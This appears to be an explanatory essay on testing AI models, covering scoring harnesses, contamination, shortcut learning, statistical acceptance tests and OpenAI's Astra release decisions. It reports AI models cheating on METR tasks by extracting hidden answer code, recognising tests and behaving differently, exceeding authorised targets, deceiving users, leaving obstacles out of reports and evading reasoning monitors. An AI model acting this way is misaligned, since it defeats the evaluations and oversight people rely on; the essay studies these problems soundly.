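Even with a perfect scorer, the result depends on the harness, which is the program that gives the model its problems and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules a player has to discover. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test (no relation to the Alignment Research Center), tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

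| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. But the harness matters much more than the effort, since Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first.

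OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move, and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

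The right harness depends on the purpose. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to how OpenAI's products run them. A company that wants to predict failures in its own product should test the model in the harness its customers will use. Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

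The tester also has to decide what to do when a model gets the right result by cheating. METR (2026) faced this decision when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

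| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, measures how often the model does the task as asked. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about an able model. However detected cheating is scored, any cheating that METR missed counts as success. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks to judge what the model could do. A tester with this problem can close the loophole and run the affected tasks again.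 The tester can also check the instructions, because METR thinks their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Problems the model has seen before

A model may also pass because its training data included the problem or its solution. The SWE-bench problems come from public projects whose code many model developers train on. The same projects contain the original programmers' solutions, and release notes and discussions also describe them. Publishing a benchmark puts another copy of the questions, and sometimes the answers, online.

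To look for signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of one problem's description and solution, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce specific details of at least some problems.

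Such knowledge can help a model pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One set of tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had this setting, and added it because it expected hidden tests to check for it. The flawed tests lowered scores and the earlier exposure raised them, so correcting only one error could have made a score less accurate.

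If a model recites a solution, it has seen that solution, but this doesn't show how much its score has gained. A model that can't recite a solution may still have seen it. A more direct test is to write new problems of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but only 7.8% in the main test, with the official harness both times. The gap might come from exposure to the public games or from a difference in difficulty. To separate the two, the tester can give both sets to people, or to a model whose training ended before the old set was published. If they do equally well on both sets, the new problems are probably no harder.

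Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used people in this way, as Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. An earlier study had found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on most of a group of analogy tests. One asked what "pqrs" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd". Lewis and Mitchell wrote versions that reordered some letters of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, and they told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, so the changes hadn't made the problems much harder for them. GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse, so their success had depended partly on the familiar order.

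Keeping problems private helps, but someone usually has access to them. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Private or less familiar problems also need a sound answer key. OpenAI found much less evidence that models had already seen the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution, but about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

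Even a model that had never seen the original problems would have had trouble with the altered alphabets if it had learned a shortcut that worked only with the usual order. Burden gives another example of a shortcut. A program that has to decide whether a film review is favourable could ignore the review, identify the film and look up its average rating. This would often give the right answer, but the program would be useless for judging customers' complaints.

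A tester can catch such shortcuts with two kinds of altered problem. The first kind changes the wording but not the right answer, such as by replacing the film's title. The second kind, which researchers call contrast sets, makes a small change that reverses the right answer, such as turning "gripping" into "dull". A program that relies on the film's rating will get some of the first kind wrong and most of the second.

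Psychologists have long used similar controls on animals and infants. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 decided that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then kept the questions the same but removed possible clues, and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. A tester can run a similar check on a multiple-choice test by showing a model only the options. If the model still picks the right ones far more often than chance, the options must contain clues.

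Controls rule out only the explanations someone has thought of. In 2007, researchers reported that infants who watched a puppet climb a hill preferred a second puppet that helped it up to one that pushed it down. They had checked whether the infants just liked upward movement. Five years later, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only when it had help. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, infants showed no preference. The first team's leader disputed the new experiments, but a study in 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

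A tester can also ask a system to explain its answer. Mitchell and her colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. When AI models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules depended on the numbers that represented colours, which were meant to be arbitrary. A model may not have used the rule it states to reach its answer, though in this study the stated rules nearly always matched the models' grids.

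The same study found that the score sometimes also understated the models' ability to find rules. When the models saw the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. To find out which ability is missing, a tester has to present the same problem in a form that doesn't require one of the abilities, for example as text instead of an image.

### Models that recognise a test

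A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly identifies 80% of tests, the tester will see a failure rate of 1%. If it also misclassifies 20% of real situations as tests, the failure rate in use will be 4%, four times the rate seen in testing.

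Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and this can become more common during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the company's published account of how it tested the model), cited in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), reports a rise from 20% to 80%. Such figures can miss models that recognise a test without writing it down. *EvalDetectBench* notes that models that don't reason in writing mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though this doesn't show that they are unaware of it.

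Li and colleagues therefore collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five direct questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The models' AUROC, which measures how well they told tests from real use (0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering), ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies did best in its family.

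This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from thinking about it unprompted or acting on it. But Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed the internal activity associated with awareness of testing, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. People who can inspect a model's internal activity can therefore suppress that activity during a test and check whether the failure rate rises, although suppressing it may also disturb other things.

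Testers can also build tests from real conversations. In one method, they remove the last answer from a recorded conversation and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages and found that the model used in the original conversation still affected how much the result looked like a test. Every judge they tried found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the least test-like. The researchers recommend using conversations from models in the same family as the one being tested. A new model has no recorded conversations, so its makers would have to use those of an earlier version.

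Real conversations also contain few of the dangerous situations that a tester may most want to study. If the tester invents those situations or simulates the tools involved, the model may detect that they aren't real. After release, the company can check a random sample of real conversations for the same behaviour and compare its rate with the rate in the test.

A model that improves on a test may only have become better at recognising the test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR might be more concerned, since the model could have learned to hide it.

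## Deciding whether performance is adequate

Even with an accurate failure rate, somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results, because people who want to release a product can find reasons to accept almost any number. When OpenAI weighed favourable scores for a GPT-4o update against its testers' unease in April 2025, it had not set a limit on how sycophantic the update could be.

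### Setting the standard

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend choosing the unit for a standard according to what the system does. Failures per hour suit a system that continuously controls a dangerous process, while an emergency shutdown system needs a limit on the chance of failure each time it has to act. For flight controls they prefer failures per flight, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, used requests as the unit. A planning program succeeded only if it planned and carried out a response before a deadline, so it could fail even when its code had no bugs.

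The company that uses a language model to answer customers' questions can count failures per question, but it also needs something to compare the model with. The table uses the model's failure rates from earlier and invented rates for the staff.

| Region | Share of use | Model's failure rate | Staff's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| Unusual | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| Difficult | 1.9% | 20% | 15% |
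| Rare | 0.1% | 50% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The model looks better overall. But if a failure on a rare question costs 1,000 times as much as any other, the model's failures cost more than twice as much as the staff's. If staff handle the rare questions and the model handles the rest, failures cost slightly less than with staff alone. The company would choose this arrangement if it set a separate limit for each region, but not if it set only a single limit on the overall rate.

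The alternative to using a system is sometimes worse than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons often fail too. The robot might also operate where no surgeon could, and then it should be compared with no operation at all.

Finally, the company has to accept some risk of a wrong decision, since luck can make a bad system pass a test or a good one fail it. Deciding whether a system is adequate is a different aim from ranking models, which is what benchmarks mostly do. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, distinguish evaluation for comparison from evaluation for assurance, which tries to establish when a system works reliably or to find a limit on how badly it can behave.

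### An acceptance test

Suppose the limit for a region is 1 failure in 1,000, and the company wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a system that only just reaches that limit. By the rule of three, it can run 3,000 tests and accept the system if none fails. A system twice as good as required, with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, passes this test with probability

(1 − 0.0005)^3000 ≈ 22%.

The company would reject it nearly four times in five. Allowing some failures in a larger test is fairer to good systems.

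| Tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at the limit | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 7,760 | 3 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 17,000 | 10 | 5% | 76% | Almost 100% |

All four plans protect customers equally well against a system at the limit. The extra tests reduce the risk that the developer will spend months improving a system that was already good enough. If the developer expects the system to be ten times better than the limit, 4,750 tests are plenty.

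A sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can reach a decision sooner. With about the same risks as the last plan in the table, the company could accept the system after roughly 5,440 passes without a failure. Each failure would raise the required number of passes by about 1,385, and the company would reject the system if failures came too quickly. On average, the company would need about 11,300 tests for a system twice as good as required and about 6,100 for one at the limit.

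The plan must also cover what happens after a rejection. A developer who keeps resubmitting an unchanged system that is exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The scorer's errors also matter at such low rates. A scorer that wrongly flagged 2% of sound answers would fail every system unless people checked the flagged answers.

### Testing many regions at once

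If the company sets the same limit for 20 regions, the correction it needs depends on what it will do with the results.

A company might test a system in 20 regions and open it to customers in whichever ones pass. If the failure rate is exactly at the limit in all 20, each region has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of regions, which reduces it from 5% to 0.25% for each. A region then needs about 6,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

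If the company will release the system only when every region passes, it needs no correction to protect customers. A system with a bad region can be released only if that region passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But this rule also makes good systems much less likely to pass: with 17,000 tests per region, a system twice as good as required in every region would pass all 20 only 0.5% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 45,000 tests per region, or 900,000 altogether. It therefore makes sense to reserve strict limits for the few regions where failures are serious and set looser ones elsewhere.

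### The limits of testing

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest by engineering standards. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Two papers argued in 1993 that testing alone could not establish reliability at this level. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, so even testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

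Some engineers hoped to avoid this wait with reliability growth models, which use the failures seen during debugging to predict how reliable a program will become. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If it kept falling by the same proportion, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs hardly ever cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

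Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives only one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could reach the same standard in 1.3 years. Flight software receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception didn't help the engineers they were writing for.

Language models that answer separate questions come closer to it, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one question in a billion would take about three billion passes, and by July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. Running the model that many times would be feasible, but somebody would have to judge three billion answers almost without error. The questions would also have to represent what people will ask in future. Models fail far too often for anyone to need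 such a test.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument, which combines test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*,

where *a* and *b* describe the assessor's earlier beliefs. An assessor who starts with no beliefs about the system gets *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

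When *a* is 1, *b* acts as a number of failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the system before testing. To claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, the assessor must start with a credit of 999,000 hours. Almost all the confidence then comes from the credit, so the assessor needs a good justification for it.

One possible justification is the developer's record. If we start from ignorance and a team has met the standard on all *n* earlier projects using the same method, the chance that its next project will also meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. They calculated that a good record followed by a long test without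 failures would justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

Separate teams can also write two versions of a program, so that the system fails only if both do. But hard problems tend to be hard for everybody. Suppose each version fails on 0.1% of easy inputs and half of hard ones, and 1% of inputs are hard. Each version then fails on 0.6% of inputs overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on about 1 input in 28,000, but they do so on 1 in 400.

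Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later found a more promising use for a second part. They paired a complicated part with one simple enough that engineers could reasonably argue it had no faults at all. If the simple part is perfect, the system is safe whenever the complicated part fails, so

chance of system failure ≤ chance that the complicated part fails × chance that the simple part is imperfect.

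If the assessor estimates the first number at 1 in 1,000 from tests and judges the second to be 1 in 100, the system's chance of failure is at most 1 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the system's actual chance of failure, which generally remains unknown, from the probability that an assessor can justify with evidence. The assessor must be careful when multiplying the two estimates, because one mistaken requirement could cause faults in both parts.

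This argument suits a safety shield like the one that keeps a warehouse robot below walking pace. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the shield has no faults, and it then works correctly 1,000 times. The assessor should then put the probability that it fails next time at no more than about 4 in 100,000, whatever its failure rate would be if it did have faults. An assessor who started from ignorance would put it at about 1 in 1,000 after the same 1,000 successes. Nobody can start out 90% sure that a large language model will never fail, so the argument doesn't apply to the model behind the shield.

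The 1993 conclusions have lasted. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before a program was in use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

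### Testing on a sample of real work

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. A tester can watch a system at work, sample records of its use, or design artificial tasks. Artificial tasks are much more common for large neural networks, but sampled records are closer to what an acceptance test requires.

OpenAI took such a sample in 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended, by simulating deployment on OpenAI's own use of Codex, its programming tool. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

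This is good evidence that Astra would behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that kind of work. It is weaker evidence about customers' work, because customers may give Codex different tasks than OpenAI's employees do. Littlewood and Strigini warned that testers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

Results for separate regions partly solve this problem. If the operational profile changes, the company can reweight the results without new tests, provided that the new questions in each region resemble the old ones.

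### After an update

Test results describe only the version tested. In an ordinary program, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to one part doesn't affect the others, but further training of a network can change connections that everything depends on. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to be confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

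The list of regions, the test problems, the operational profile and the record of earlier updates all remain useful after an update. If ten updates have made nothing worse, the formula for a developer's record gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will make something worse. The company might also give old passes less weight, for example by counting 10,000 of them as 1,000. How much less is a judgement, which the company should be able to support with what happened after similar changes. A new instruction in the system prompt also counts as an update, as Anthropic found when a request for shorter answers made Claude worse at programming.

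A regression test gives the old and new versions the same problems, to see whether anything has got worse. Suppose the results on 3,000 problems are:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 2,900 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 40 |

The old version failed 60 problems and the new one failed 80. The versions got the same result on 2,940 problems, so only the other 60 help show which is better. The new version did worse on 40 of these and better on 20. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the update has probably made the system worse. The evidence would be weaker if the results came from two separate samples, where a gap between 60 and 80 failures would arise by chance about 9% of the time. When testers compare 20 regions in this way, they need the Bonferroni correction again, or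 they will often raise a false alarm.

A comparison like this is valid only if it uses the same test for both versions. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. It also changed some of its alignment tests and published new results for Astra on the revised tests, which were needed to compare later models with it fairly.

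Regression tests also need a fixed limit on the failure rate. If a company accepts any version whose failure rate is at most 10% higher than the previous version's, the rate could be 2.6 times as high after ten updates, even though every update passed.

### Staged release and monitoring

Releasing a system to a few users first can limit the damage from failures that a company's tests missed. Suppose the system will eventually give 10 million answers a day and fails once in 100,000 answers. If 1% of users get it first, it will fail about once a day, and there is a 95% chance of at least one failure within three days. But if users report only one failure in 50, the company would have to wait 150 days for the same chance of hearing about one. It should therefore check a random sample of answers as well as waiting for complaints, and decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the system.

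New medical treatments similarly go through staged trials, followed by monitoring of the wider population (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*). A US database of reported side effects helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation. This led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

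In a phased release, the early users need to resemble the later ones. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported one such release on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to get it over the following days. A few days of use at selected organisations could expose a common fault, but would reveal little about rare failures or about how the model performs for people who use ChatGPT for personal advice. Some access restrictions instead limit who can misuse a model. Futurum Group notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable cybersecurity configurations for vetted users.

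After release, the company can compare new results with the acceptance test. Suppose a model passed that test with 10 failures in 17,000 tests, or 0.6 in 1,000. Experts then check 5,000 random answers from real use and find nine failures, or 1.8 in 1,000. Combining the two samples gives 0.9 in 1,000, which is still under the limit. But if the failure rate had stayed the same, nine or more of the 19 failures would fall in the smaller sample only about 2% of the time. The failure rate has probably risen, and combining the samples hides the increase. The company should rely on the new sample and find out whether customers are asking harder questions or the model is doing worse on the same kinds of questions.

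Monitoring can also improve the next round of tests. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a company discovering that a model's programs work but users often misunderstand and misapply them. The company could then test both whether the code runs and whether people can read it.

### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI's three release decisions about its Astra models between September and November 2026 show how a leading company states its standards. One kind of standard is a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching this threshold obliges the company to strengthen its safeguards, but the threshold doesn't limit how often the model may misbehave.

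OpenAI mostly judged behaviour by comparing each model with an earlier one. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but how far it rules out a low failure rate for Astra depends on the number of runs. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a separate simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers. Whether Astra looks better than its predecessor at staying within limits therefore depends on the test.

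OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced in late September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint also reports that it sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said that training a model not to give up on hard tasks can also make it more likely to exceed its instructions.

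The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later.

| Version | Decision | Main alignment evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released from 3 September | Stayed within its target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol often did not; about half as many serious warnings |
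| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released | More deceptive than its predecessor; sometimes exceeded its permission |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released on 17 November | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests; more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that the new models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) less well than before, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse.

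In thezvi's view, similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, tests become more misleading and the challenges grow. Models' greater awareness of being tested supports this view. A model that does longer tasks with less supervision can also do more damage each time it fails.

One of Jain's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was how it described its work to users, and leaving obstacles out of a report is a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse than GPT-6. But Jain didn't give a figure for the required standard in either account of the decision. If OpenAI had stated a limit beforehand, such as one misleading report in 1,000 tasks, outsiders could check whether GPT-6.2 had met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed.
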